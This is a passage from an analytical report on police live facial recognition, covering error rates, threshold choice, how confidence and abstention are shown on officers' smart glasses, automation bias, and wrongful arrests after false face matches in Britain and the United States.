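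The FPIR figures are much less certain than the TPIR figures. The rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts from three volunteers, and its standard error (0.13 percentage points) is almost as large as the rate (0.17 percent). The real rate could easily be double the published one. Because a few people caused all the false alerts, the FPIR is also an average over people with very different risks. Most people will never set off an alert, while somebody who resembles a face on the list may set one off every time they pass a camera.

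### Why a body camera will probably do worse

Almost all the test conditions made recognition easier than it would be for an officer on patrol. The cameras were fixed, and two of them together covered the area. Every recording day was bright and sunny. The volunteers did not have to look at the camera, but the testers asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached it. Some volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses, which made the test a little more realistic.

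The reference photographs were also unusually good. A photographer took each one to the police standard for custody pictures, with even lighting and a plain grey background, on the same day the volunteer walked past the cameras. Pictures on a real watchlist may be years old.

Even in these conditions, the TPIR at threshold 55 ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another at Piccadilly Circus. Differences between the volunteers may explain some of this variation, but results will probably vary more for a camera on the chest of a walking officer at night than they did for fixed cameras on sunny days. Blur and steep angles usually lower the match score between two pictures of the same person, so the main effect should be more misses. The effect on false alerts is harder to predict and depends partly on whether the system rejects poor images before comparing them.

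The laboratory also used recordings, so the test provides no evidence on speed. The College of Policing advises forces to measure recognition time, the delay between a person passing the camera and the alert. An officer wearing glasses may have only a few seconds before the person has gone by. An alert that arrives after that is a miss in practice, even if the software counts it as a success.

### A worked example

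Suppose a force uses the Corsight software at threshold 55 with a watchlist of 7,000 faces, and the cameras record 500,000 passes. The sizes of the crowd and the watchlist are invented, but the error rates come from the test.

The FPIR for 18,000 images was 1 in 5,700. A list of 7,000 is about two-fifths as long, so the FPIR falls to about 1 in 14,700. Over 500,000 passes, that gives about 34 false alerts.

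If 1 pass in 5,000 is by someone on the list, there are 100 such passes and the system catches 89 of them. It also produces 34 false alerts, so about 72 percent of the 123 alerts officers receive are correct. If only 1 pass in 50,000 is by a listed person, there are ten such passes, and the same software, threshold and list produce about nine correct alerts. There are still 34 false alerts, so only about 21 percent of alerts are correct.

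The same calculation at the other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | False alerts in 500,000 passes | Alerts correct if 1 pass in 5,000 is by a listed person | Alerts correct if 1 pass in 50,000 is by a listed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 234 | 29% | 4% |
| 50 | 102 | 47% | 8% |
| 55 | 34 | 72% | 21% |
| 60 | 10 | 90% | 47% |

A buyer can find the break-even point by dividing FPIR by TPIR. At threshold 55 it is about 1 in 13,000. If people on the list make up a smaller share of passes than that, most alerts will be wrong.

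The example also shows how loose the existing British guidance is. The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios. A system at that limit would raise 500 false alerts in this crowd. Only 15 percent of its alerts would be correct in the easier case, and fewer than 2 percent in the harder one.

### What happened in London

Two London police forces have published figures that look contradictory until one separates FPIR from precision.

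The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and had ten false alerts, which it gives as a rate of 0.0003 percent. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

That percentage is a share of all the faces scanned. False alerts make up a much larger, but still small, share of alerts. The local news site South East Londoner reports from deployment records that 0.56 percent of the force's alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. If that share applies to the year in the force's report, ten false alerts would mean roughly 2,000 alerts in total.

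British Transport Police began a facial recognition trial at London stations in February 2026. By June, the system had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Over the full six months, it scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced no further alerts, according to figures quoted in Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). The trial cost over £320,000.

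The false alert rate at the stations was therefore about 0.0002 percent, slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's. Every alert was wrong, but that does not show that the software was inaccurate. A system that makes one mistake in half a million passes will have a precision of zero if that mistake is its only alert.

The Croydon cameras make a good comparison because the crowd was almost the same size. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert from more than 470,000 passes. The trial led to 173 arrests, so if each arrest followed its own alert, more than 99 percent of alerts were correct.

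British Transport Police offered an explanation for their result. A spokesperson quoted by Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, pointed to a "deliberately high threshold" meant to reduce misidentification. The threshold is unlikely to be the main reason. British Transport Police set it at 0.64, and the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the same minimum setting for deployments that found several people in a few hours. (These forces' software scores matches from 0 to 1, so 0.64 cannot be compared with Corsight's 55.)

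The watchlists are a better explanation. The Metropolitan Police used about 16,800 images in early 2026. British Transport Police planned for lists of several hundred to a few thousand, and included only people of interest to their own force. During the station operations, officers arrested four people who turned out to be wanted by other forces. The cameras could not have flagged them unless they were also on the British Transport Police list.

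Another possible explanation is that the system missed people who were on the list. The published figures cannot rule this out. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) warns that a busier area can cause more misses as well as more false alerts, and London stations are very busy. Nobody knows how many listed people walked through, so nobody can calculate the TPIR from the trial. The only way to measure it is to put staff or volunteers on a test watchlist and have them walk past, as the laboratory did. Since the force extended the trial in August, it has had three correct alerts, all for people who were complying with their court conditions. The system can therefore recognise somebody in a station, but its miss rate there is still unknown.

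The station figures would be poor evidence for buying the system even if its TPIR were perfect, because good software does not make up for a badly chosen list or location. The system scanned the faces of half a million people, and in six months the police found nobody through it.

### Estimating how many listed people will pass

A buyer needs a value for q before setting the threshold, and a guess can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 11 alerts from 34,400 faces in Manchester city centre on 29 December 2025, about 1 in 3,100, and eight from 7,397 a week later, about 1 in 920. The watchlists were of similar length and the register records no false alerts for either day, so most of the difference probably came from who was in the city centre.

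The range in Western Australia was about as wide. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), the state's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months. They made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and located ten people for welfare checks. If those groups cover all the correct alerts and do not overlap, the system raised about one alert per 4,800 faces. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, it raised 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, or about one per 15,000.

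The Australian trial also had nine false alerts. The police describe this as an error rate of 0.00065 percent, which is arithmetically correct as a share of faces scanned, though Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes the method of calculation. As a share of alerts, on the same assumption about overlap, the rate is about 3 percent, nearly 5,000 times higher. A force should publish both rates and the number of alerts, because either rate alone is misleading.

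Many correct alerts lead to no arrest, as with the stops at the Notting Hill Carnival. The Metropolitan Police recorded 33 alerts, none of them false, from four deployments on 6 and 8 January 2026. Fifteen led to an arrest and 14 led to no action, so a buyer who counts every correct alert as a success will overestimate the benefit.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on how bad each error is. Raising it always swaps some false alerts for some extra misses, and the swap is worthwhile as long as:

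false alerts avoided × harm of a false alert > extra misses × harm of a miss

The Corsight results make it possible to put numbers on this. For the invented crowd of 500,000 and list of 7,000, each step up the scale avoids the following number of false alerts for every additional miss:

| Step | False alerts avoided per extra miss, 1 pass in 5,000 by a listed person | False alerts avoided per extra miss, 1 pass in 50,000 by a listed person |
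|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | 63 | 630 |
| 50 to 55 | 28 | 280 |
| 55 to 60 | 9 | 94 |
| 60 to 63 | at most 3 | at most 27 |

Suppose a force is looking for suspects in violent crimes and judges that missing one is as bad as 20 false alerts. Where listed people are fairly common, it should raise the threshold to 55 but no further, because going to 60 avoids only nine false alerts for each extra suspect missed. Where they are ten times rarer, raising it to 60 is clearly worthwhile, and raising it to 63 may be too. A lower threshold there would catch very few extra suspects but flag just as many innocent people as it would where listed people are more common.

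For old warrants over minor offences, a force might reasonably decide that stopping the wrong person is at least as bad as missing the wanted one. It should then set the threshold at 63 or higher, if it uses the system for such warrants at all.

Searching for a missing child is different partly because the list can be so short. At threshold 45, the Corsight results imply about one false alert in 750,000 passes for a list of 20 faces. The police can therefore use a low threshold and still trouble very few families, if the children are on a separate list with its own threshold. That estimate comes from custody photographs of people aged 12 and over, so a force would have to test younger children's faces separately.

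The harm of a false alert is the hardest number to choose. The ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 lost a few minutes at most. But in February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson. According to South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. An officer who receives alerts on glasses may have no second person to reject a bad match, so a buyer should assume that a false alert on glasses does more harm than one from a van.

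Adding up the harms also raises a problem of fairness. The public as a whole gains when the police catch a violent suspect, but a false alert harms one person, and may harm the same person repeatedly. A force should therefore set a maximum FPIR first, and compare harms only to choose among the thresholds that meet it.

The maximum FPIR must depend on how many cameras there will be. At an FPIR of 1 in 14,700, an officer whose glasses scan 3,000 faces in a shift would get a false alert about once every five shifts, but 1,000 such officers would get around 200 a day between them. To keep that below 20, the force would need an FPIR of about 1 in 150,000.

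A requirement for the supplier might read: "With 7,000 reference images, the system raises no more than one false alert per 150,000 passes by people not on the watchlist, and recognizes volunteers who are on it in at least 80 percent of their passes. Both limits apply to cameras worn by walking officers, by day and at night." The figures are placeholders. If a supplier cannot meet both limits, the buyer can shorten the watchlist, give the glasses to fewer officers or decide not to buy.

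The force also has to recheck the threshold whenever the watchlist grows. If the list doubles from 7,000 to 14,000 images, so does the number of false alerts. Raising the threshold by about 3.5 points would bring false alerts back down with the Corsight software, but it would also miss about two more of every hundred people on the list who walk past.

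## Telling the officer how sure the system is

Every alert that reaches an officer has passed the match threshold, some barely and some by a wide margin. If the glasses show the same red box for both, the officer can't tell a strong alert from a weak one. The officer also can't tell a failed search from one that found no match unless the device shows a different message for each.

### Why a score of 93 is not a 93 percent chance

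The software calculates a match score from two images, on a scale that its designers choose. If a supplier replaced every score with ten times its square root, the software would still rank all pairs of faces in the same order, and with the threshold converted in the same way it would raise the same alerts. But a score of 93 would become 96, and a score of 60 would become 77.

Like alert precision, the chance that a particular alert is right also depends on who passes the camera. The calculation is simplest with odds (odds of nine to one are a 90 percent chance). For alerts whose scores fall in a given range:

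Odds that the alert is right = q ÷ (1 − q) × (share of listed passes with a correct alert in the range ÷ share of other passes with a false alert in it)

As before, q is the share of passes by people on the watchlist. The Corsight test results give the following chances for the invented crowd of 500,000 passes and list of 7,000 faces:

| Match score | False alerts | Correct alerts if 1 pass in 5,000 is by a listed person | Chance that an alert is right | Correct alerts if 1 pass in 50,000 is by a listed person | Chance that an alert is right |
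|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | 132 | 2.1 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 50 to 55 | 68 | 2.4 | 3% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 55 to 60 | 24 | 2.6 | 10% | 0.3 | 1% |
| 60 and above | 10 | 86.7 | 90% | 8.7 | 47% |

Where listed people are more common, about 72 percent of alerts are right with the threshold at 55, but few individual alerts are close to 72 percent likely to be right. About 96 alerts score 60 or more, and nine in ten of those are right. Another 27 score between 55 and 60, and only one in ten of those is right.

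The percentages are rough because they are based on 48 false alerts in the original test, and only two of those were in the top row. Both scored below 63, so even in that row, an alert at 61 probably deserves less trust than one at 70.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the alerts it labels "90 percent", about nine in ten should be correct. To achieve this, testers record passes by people whose identity they know, using the cameras, lighting and kind of watchlist that officers will have. They then fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. A common choice is the logistic curve:

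Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The test data determine a and b. The testers then check the curve on new passes, because any curve fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data.

The conversion fails when the officer moves to a place with a different crowd. The table uses the same software and watchlist for both crowds, but the chance in the top row falls from 90 to 47 percent. If only the share of listed people has changed, an engineer can correct the curve by adjusting a, which falls by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) when listed people become ten times rarer. Lengthening the watchlist to 14,000 faces also lowers the chance, from 90 to 82 percent, if no more listed people pass than before. A new camera, a software update or winter darkness can change b as well as a, and then the testers need new recordings.

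This is a bigger problem for glasses than for a van, because an officer can walk from a shopping street to a railway station in ten minutes. Even in one part of Manchester, the rate of alerts differed threefold between two days. A percentage on the lens would look more precise than it is. When an officer starts a search, q is the chance that the database contains a picture of the person being scanned, which depends on why the officer chose that person.

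If 72 percent of the alerts in a crowd were correct, a system that labelled every alert "72 percent" would be perfectly calibrated for that crowd, but it would not help the officer decide which alerts to doubt. A requirement should therefore cover each category of alert that the officer sees. It might read: "Of the alerts shown as 'likely match', at least 85 percent are correct in every district where officers use the device. The device shows no name for a category of alert that is wrong more than half the time." These figures are placeholders, and the force needs enough alerts in each district to check whether the system meets them.

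### When the system should give no answer

A system abstains when it gives no answer because its evidence is too weak. The buyer has to specify when the system should abstain, because face matching software can always find a nearest face on the list, however poor the resemblance.

| Problem | Test, with placeholder values | Message | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image too poor | The face is smaller, more blurred or turned further away than the faces in the acceptance tests | "Image too poor to search" | Take one more photograph, if the person agrees or the law allows it |
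| Two candidates too close | The two best candidates are different people, with scores less than 3 points apart | "No single match" | Identify the person another way |
| Repeated scans disagree | Two scans of the same person return different people | "Results conflict. Identity unknown" | Stop scanning and discard both names |
| Reference photo too old | The photo is older than any in the tests, with a shorter limit for children | "Photo too old to compare" | Ask for a newer photo |
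| Connection lost | No reply within 5 seconds, or the list on the device is out of date | "Not connected. No search" | Call the control room |

A tester can deliberately create the situation in each row of the table, for example by loading photographs of identical twins or switching off the network during a search.

Scans of the same person that disagree are a clear sign of error. But an officer who scans someone five times and gets the same name each time has little more evidence than after the first scan, because someone who resembles a wanted man will still resemble him in the next photograph. In the Corsight test, three volunteers caused all seven false alerts at threshold 55.

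The police force should use its own tests to set the maximum age of a photograph, rather than rely on a promise like the one in Delhi about 20-year-old pictures. An offline database, such as the one Delhi's police use with their glasses, works without a connection but goes out of date with no visible sign. The device must therefore check the database's date before every search.

A device could avoid all mistakes by never answering, so the buyer also needs to limit how often it abstains, with a requirement such as "The device gives an answer in at least 80 percent of daylight searches on a person standing still." During continuous scanning, the device should abstain without alerting the officer, because a crowd contains hundreds of blurred faces that the officer can do nothing about.

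Unlike all of these messages, "no match" means the search was completed, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. At threshold 55, the Corsight software missed 11 percent of passes by people on the list. If an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a man is a particular wanted person on the watchlist, the chance after "no match" is still about 10 percent. The device must therefore never present "no match" as "safe", and a tick or a cheerful tone would be as misleading as Delhi's green box.

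### Two names for one woman in Oregon

On 30 October 2025, American immigration agents arrested a farmworker in Woodburn, Oregon, identified in court only as M-J-M-A-. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the operation from the court's opinion and testimony. Officers had gone to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or past contact with immigration authorities. They ran number plates through a database, found that a white van's registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. One of the agents testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

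A Customs and Border Protection officer photographed a woman with Mobile Fortify, an app that searches federal databases by face, after she exercised her right not to answer questions. She was in handcuffs and looking down, and the officer moved her to get the picture, according to testimony quoted in Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026). The app returned a similar-looking person, but the officer was not sure it was her. A second photograph returned someone else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Biometric Update's *Data quotas and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement* adds that she held a valid visitor's visa and was seeking asylum, and that agents tried to question her based on the results.

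ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. This claim conflates whether the face matches the record with whether the record is correct. A correct match can still lead to an outdated record, and the judge in the Oregon case warned that the data behind these tools could point agents towards people who were in the country lawfully.

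The officer holding the phone was more cautious than ICE. Wired reports that he testified the app showed no confidence level for a match, so he had to compare the faces himself. The court concluded that the officers had only a possible match and would have needed fingerprints to be certain.

Under the abstention rule for conflicting scans, the app should have withdrawn both names as soon as the second one appeared and displayed "Results conflict. Identity unknown." If her face was still turned down in the first photograph, the rule on image quality should have prevented even the first search.

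The order of the checks in the app made the mistake harder to correct. According to a government privacy document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the agent photographs the face first and can take contactless fingerprints if the app finds no match. A false match can therefore lead the agent to skip the fingerprints, which are more reliable. A better design would also offer fingerprints when results conflict, provided the officer has the legal power to take them.

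Repeated scans also burden the person being scanned. An advocacy group's advisory, *Mobile Fortify*, states that the Department of Homeland Security keeps each new photograph for 15 years, whether or not it matches anyone. A specification should allow only one retry and require the device to log every attempt. Otherwise, an officer can keep scanning until a name appears and then write down only that name.

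Abstention might not have prevented the arrest, because the agents detained her before they used the app. The court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows that ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day and had released her by 4 November. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred immigration officers in Oregon from arresting anyone without a warrant unless they first had probable cause to believe that person was likely to escape before they could get one. His order set no standard for face recognition. The government appealed in April.

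The case also shows why the device should keep its own log. *Judge calls for more ICE agents on witness stand* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in November the judge found that an ICE officer had lied in an official arrest record, and that nobody could rely on the agency's reports of warrantless arrests. A court could compare an officer's account with a log of what the screen displayed and when.

### Tone, word, number or photograph

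A tone or vibration leaves the officer's eyes free, but it can't convey a name or how strong the evidence is. It works best with a single meaning, such as "there is a message to look at when you can".

Customs and Border Protection made a version of its app for local police. According to the *Mobile Fortify* advisory, this version gave no detailed information about the person and directed the officer either to release them or to contact ICE. An officer who receives only an instruction has nothing to compare with the person standing there and cannot catch a mistake.

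A verbal category such as "possible match" is quick to read, but two officers may understand it differently. The force has to tie each category to measured results and teach officers what it means. Wording also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that may have been due to chance. A police device could likewise display a blunt warning such as "This may be the wrong person."

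Numbers give more detail, but officers can easily misread a percentage in the way described at the start of this section. If a force wants a number, a count from its own records is harder to misunderstand: "Last month, 9 in 10 alerts like this in this area were right."

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed its predictions more closely when confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no more accurate. To correct a model, people need information that it lacks. Police officers often have such information, for example from a person's tattoo, their voice or the date of birth on their bank card, so a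 display that lists details to check is probably more useful than one with a more exact percentage.

Side-by-side photographs let the officer check the evidence and disagree with the software, but a label next to the photographs changes how people judge them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some also saw a label with a decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person, that the faces were the same or different. These labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source the volunteers thought they came from.

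The labels didn't affect how well the volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling a pair a match. This is a form of automation bias, and telling officers to look harder probably won't fix it, because the volunteers were already looking. The designer could instead show the two photographs without a verdict and reveal the category only after the officer has made a judgement. That takes a few more seconds, so it is more suitable for identifying a lost child than a suspect who is walking away.

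Telling people how reliable a system is seems to help them judge how much to rely on it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested 24 people in a simulation of a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The device recognises friendly soldiers by a signal from their transponders and shows "unknown" if it gets no signal, which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. An officer faces the same ambiguity with "no match". The half of the participants who were told how reliable the device was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than the others. A police force could easily do the same by telling officers at the start of each shift how many of the previous month's alerts in their area were correct.

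For identification, the best starting point is probably a vibration followed by two photographs, the date of the older one, and a detail to check. The text might read, "Possible match. Photo from 2019. The wanted man has a scar on his left hand." None of these experiments tested officers receiving face alerts on the street, so a buyer would still have to compare this display with simpler ones.

### How much an officer can take in

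More information on the lens leaves an officer less attention for the person in front of them. *Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders* (Argo, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 papers, 45 of them about police, on displays that overlay information on the wearer's view. It includes early prototypes and does not grade the studies' quality. Twenty of the papers proposed highlighting objects or people. According to the review, a central difficulty with highlighting is attracting attention without causing clutter or mental overload.

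Some results are encouraging. Argo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ntoa and colleagues with DARLENE, a police headset that marks people and objects with a shaded box, a label and a confidence level. Under stress, users had a better grasp of what was happening around them and did not find the work more demanding. The experiment tested the display as a whole, so it does not show whether the confidence level itself helped.

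In another study from the review, a line leading from the wearer to a target cut search time by five seconds and improved accuracy by 12 percent. After a false alert, such a line would draw the officer's eyes just as effectively to the wrong person and away from everyone else. It should therefore appear only for the strongest category of alert.

The first responders interviewed for a third study suggested that highlighting a doorknob and the direction the door opens could be more useful than highlighting the whole door. The equivalent for a face alert is to point out a scar the officer should check, rather than draw a box around the man.

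Text placed in front of the eyes still distracts people from the scene behind it. In *Google Glass: A Driver Distraction Cause or Cure?* (Sawyer and colleagues, 2014), people in a driving simulator exchanged messages on smart glasses or a phone until an emergency forced them to brake. The glasses distracted drivers less than the phone did, but drivers using either device still did worse than drivers who were not messaging. An officer talking to a nervous stranger has a different task, but also has to notice a sudden movement in time.

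Marking people who do not match may be the largest source of clutter. If the device put a green box around everyone it failed to match, an officer whose glasses scan 3,000 faces in an eight-hour shift would see about six boxes a minute. With the Corsight software at threshold 55, a list of 7,000 and one listed person per 5,000 passes, the same officer would get fewer than one alert per shift. Removing the green boxes would eliminate nearly all the messages without losing anything the officer could safely act on.

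Too many false alerts also teach people to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task and interrupted it with alarms, some of them false. For most participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If officers did the same when only 21 percent of alerts were correct, as in the crowd with fewer listed people, they would ignore about four alerts in five. If they chose which alerts to ignore at random, and the software detected 89 percent of listed people, they would respond to alerts for only 19 percent of listed people. Officers who can compare photographs should do better than chance, which is another reason to provide the photographs.

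A buyer can turn these findings into limits, though no study has established the exact numbers for police work:

- The device shows one message at a time, of no more than 12 words, at the edge of the officer's view.
- Photographs open only when the officer asks for them.
- Identity alerts wait while the officer is driving, running or holding a weapon. Urgent threat warnings need their own rules.
- An alert about a passer-by disappears after ten seconds, or sooner if the person has left the area.
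- No officer receives more than one false identity alert in five shifts, averaged over a month.

If alerts exceed the last limit, the force should raise the threshold or shorten the watchlist. Extra alerts held in a queue would reach officers only after the people concerned had walked away.

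## Checking an identification before acting on it

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away. Software had matched his face to that of a man in recorded video. Choudhury says the man looked about ten years younger. Officers held him for ten hours. According to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*, Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but defended the arrest, saying it rested on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" of the images.

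A human had made the decision and made the same mistake as the software. Police forces often present a human decision as the safeguard against false matches, but it only works if the officer can notice an error, has time to look for it and is willing to act on it.

### How well people match strangers' faces

People tend to overestimate how well they can match the faces of strangers, because most can recognise a friend even in a bad photograph. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar task, and long-serving officers did no better than newcomers. Some individuals were very accurate, however, so a police force would probably gain more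 from choosing reviewers by a test than by rank.

People match faces less accurately when software has picked the candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues showed people a face with a list of candidates that software had selected from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 percent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day performed no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

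This is probably because the software selects lookalikes. Obviously different faces rarely score high enough to raise an alert, so most false alerts that reach an officer show faces that are hard to tell apart. An officer who sees a resemblance has therefore mostly confirmed that the software found a similar face, which is weak evidence that it found the right person.

A visual check can still remove many errors. In the crowd where 1 pass in 50,000 is by a listed person, the Corsight software gave about nine correct alerts and 34 false ones. If officers accept every correct alert and 14 percent of the false ones, about five false alerts remain, and the share of alerts that are correct rises from 21 to 65 percent. If they accept half the false alerts, 17 remain and the share rises only to 34 percent. Neither error rate comes from police officers on a street, so a force needs to measure its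 own.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, weakens the check further. The "same person" labels that Howard and colleagues tested produced a mild form of it. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed people the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90 percent of the time. The participants became more accurate than they were alone, but less accurate than the system. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions.

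In these experiments, people had only faces to judge by. An officer can also ask a question, read a driving licence or notice that a man is far too tall to be the person identified, and a checking procedure should make full use of this extra evidence.

### Where the checks failed in the United States

In 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. The list includes only publicly known cases, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It is more useful as a record of the evidence against the matches that police had or could easily have obtained.

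| Evidence against the match | Person arrested | Could an officer use it to check a live alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | Trevis Williams | Yes, if the watchlist record gives height and weight |
| Tattoos covering both arms | Michael Oliver | Yes, unless sleeves hide them |
| Eight months pregnant | Porcha Woodruff | Rarely, because the reference photo may be older than the pregnancy |
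| Lived far from the crime | Kimberlee Williams, Randal Quran Reid, Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps | No, because it concerns who committed the crime |
| DNA and fingerprint results still to come | Nijeer Parks | Fingerprints only, with a portable scanner and the legal power to use it |
| Genuine identity documents | Jason Killinger | Yes |

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, The New York Times reported that August. Williams is 6 feet 2, but software returned him as one of several candidates, and she then picked him out of a set of photographs.

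Her choice depended on the software's match, although it looked like separate evidence. A line-up normally tests a witness's memory by placing the suspect among people who fit the witness's description. If software has chosen one of the faces because it resembles the culprit, a witness may well pick it even when the culprit is absent. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Williams's height was better evidence because it did not depend on his face, and it counted against the match.

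In the case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, the police in Fargo, North Dakota, did make a comparison. They were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that, after software matched Lipps with the bank's video, an officer apparently compared the video with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. These show her appearance, which the software had already compared, but not where she was when the money was withdrawn.

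US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. While she was in jail, her lawyer asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She got out on Christmas Eve. Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, pointed out that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found enough evidence to charge her. But prosecutors who rely on a detective's account of a match have not checked the match itself, so their review gave Lipps little protection. She lost her house, her car and her dog while in jail, and in September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

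Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 is the closest of these cases to an alert sent to an officer. A casino's cameras flagged him as a man the casino had banned. Killinger could answer questions, and according to his lawsuit he gave the officer a valid Nevada driving licence and other papers in his name. The officer trusted the match, suspected that the documents were false, and arrested him for trespassing. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed his identity.

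Automation bias is most harmful in a case like this, because the officer treats evidence against the match as evidence of deceit. If the officer thinks a driving licence can only mean that the man is Killinger or that he is a good forger, no document the man shows can clear him.

At least one more case has come to light since the ACLU published its list. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his allegation that the detective relied solely on a face match, although the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. A written warning that a match "is not proof of identity" is easy to add to a policy or a screen, but these cases suggest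 that it has little effect on how officers use matches.

### What carries over to live alerts

Most of the 14 cases began with a search of recorded images, which police use to identify who might have committed a crime. A live alert indicates only that a passer-by may be a person already named on a watchlist, so an alibi for the crime is not evidence that the match is wrong. If a camera had flagged Angela Lipps because of the warrant in her name, the alert would have been correct, and an officer who checked her documents would have confirmed it.

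Something similar happened to Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list. In 2021 security staff at a military base in Oklahoma made a routine identity check and found warrants for her from Maryland, where she had never been. They had identified her correctly, but police had obtained the warrants after a false face match, and she spent six months in jail. No check in the street can catch this kind of error, so before a force loads the watchlist, it has to find out whether each warrant depends on an earlier face search and, if so, what other evidence supports it.

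Her case also shows how a warning can disappear as a message is passed on. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties were told only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as her. The same can happen within a minute on a police radio, when "possible face match" becomes "we've identified him". An alert should keep the words "possible face match" wherever the system forwards it.

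In other ways a live alert is easier to check. The watchlist usually names a known person, whose record may include a height, a date of birth, tattoos and fingerprints, and the officer can compare the passer-by with that record. But the officer has only seconds or minutes to do this, while a detective has days. An innocent man may also be angry or nervous when police stop him for no apparent reason, and an officer who already believes the alert may take this for guilt.

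### Shaun Thompson and the ten false alerts in London

Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge on 23 February 2024 after the force's live cameras flagged him. Thompson volunteers with a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. The police were looking for his brother. The judgment by Holgate and Farbey records that the software had matched Thompson with this brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him.

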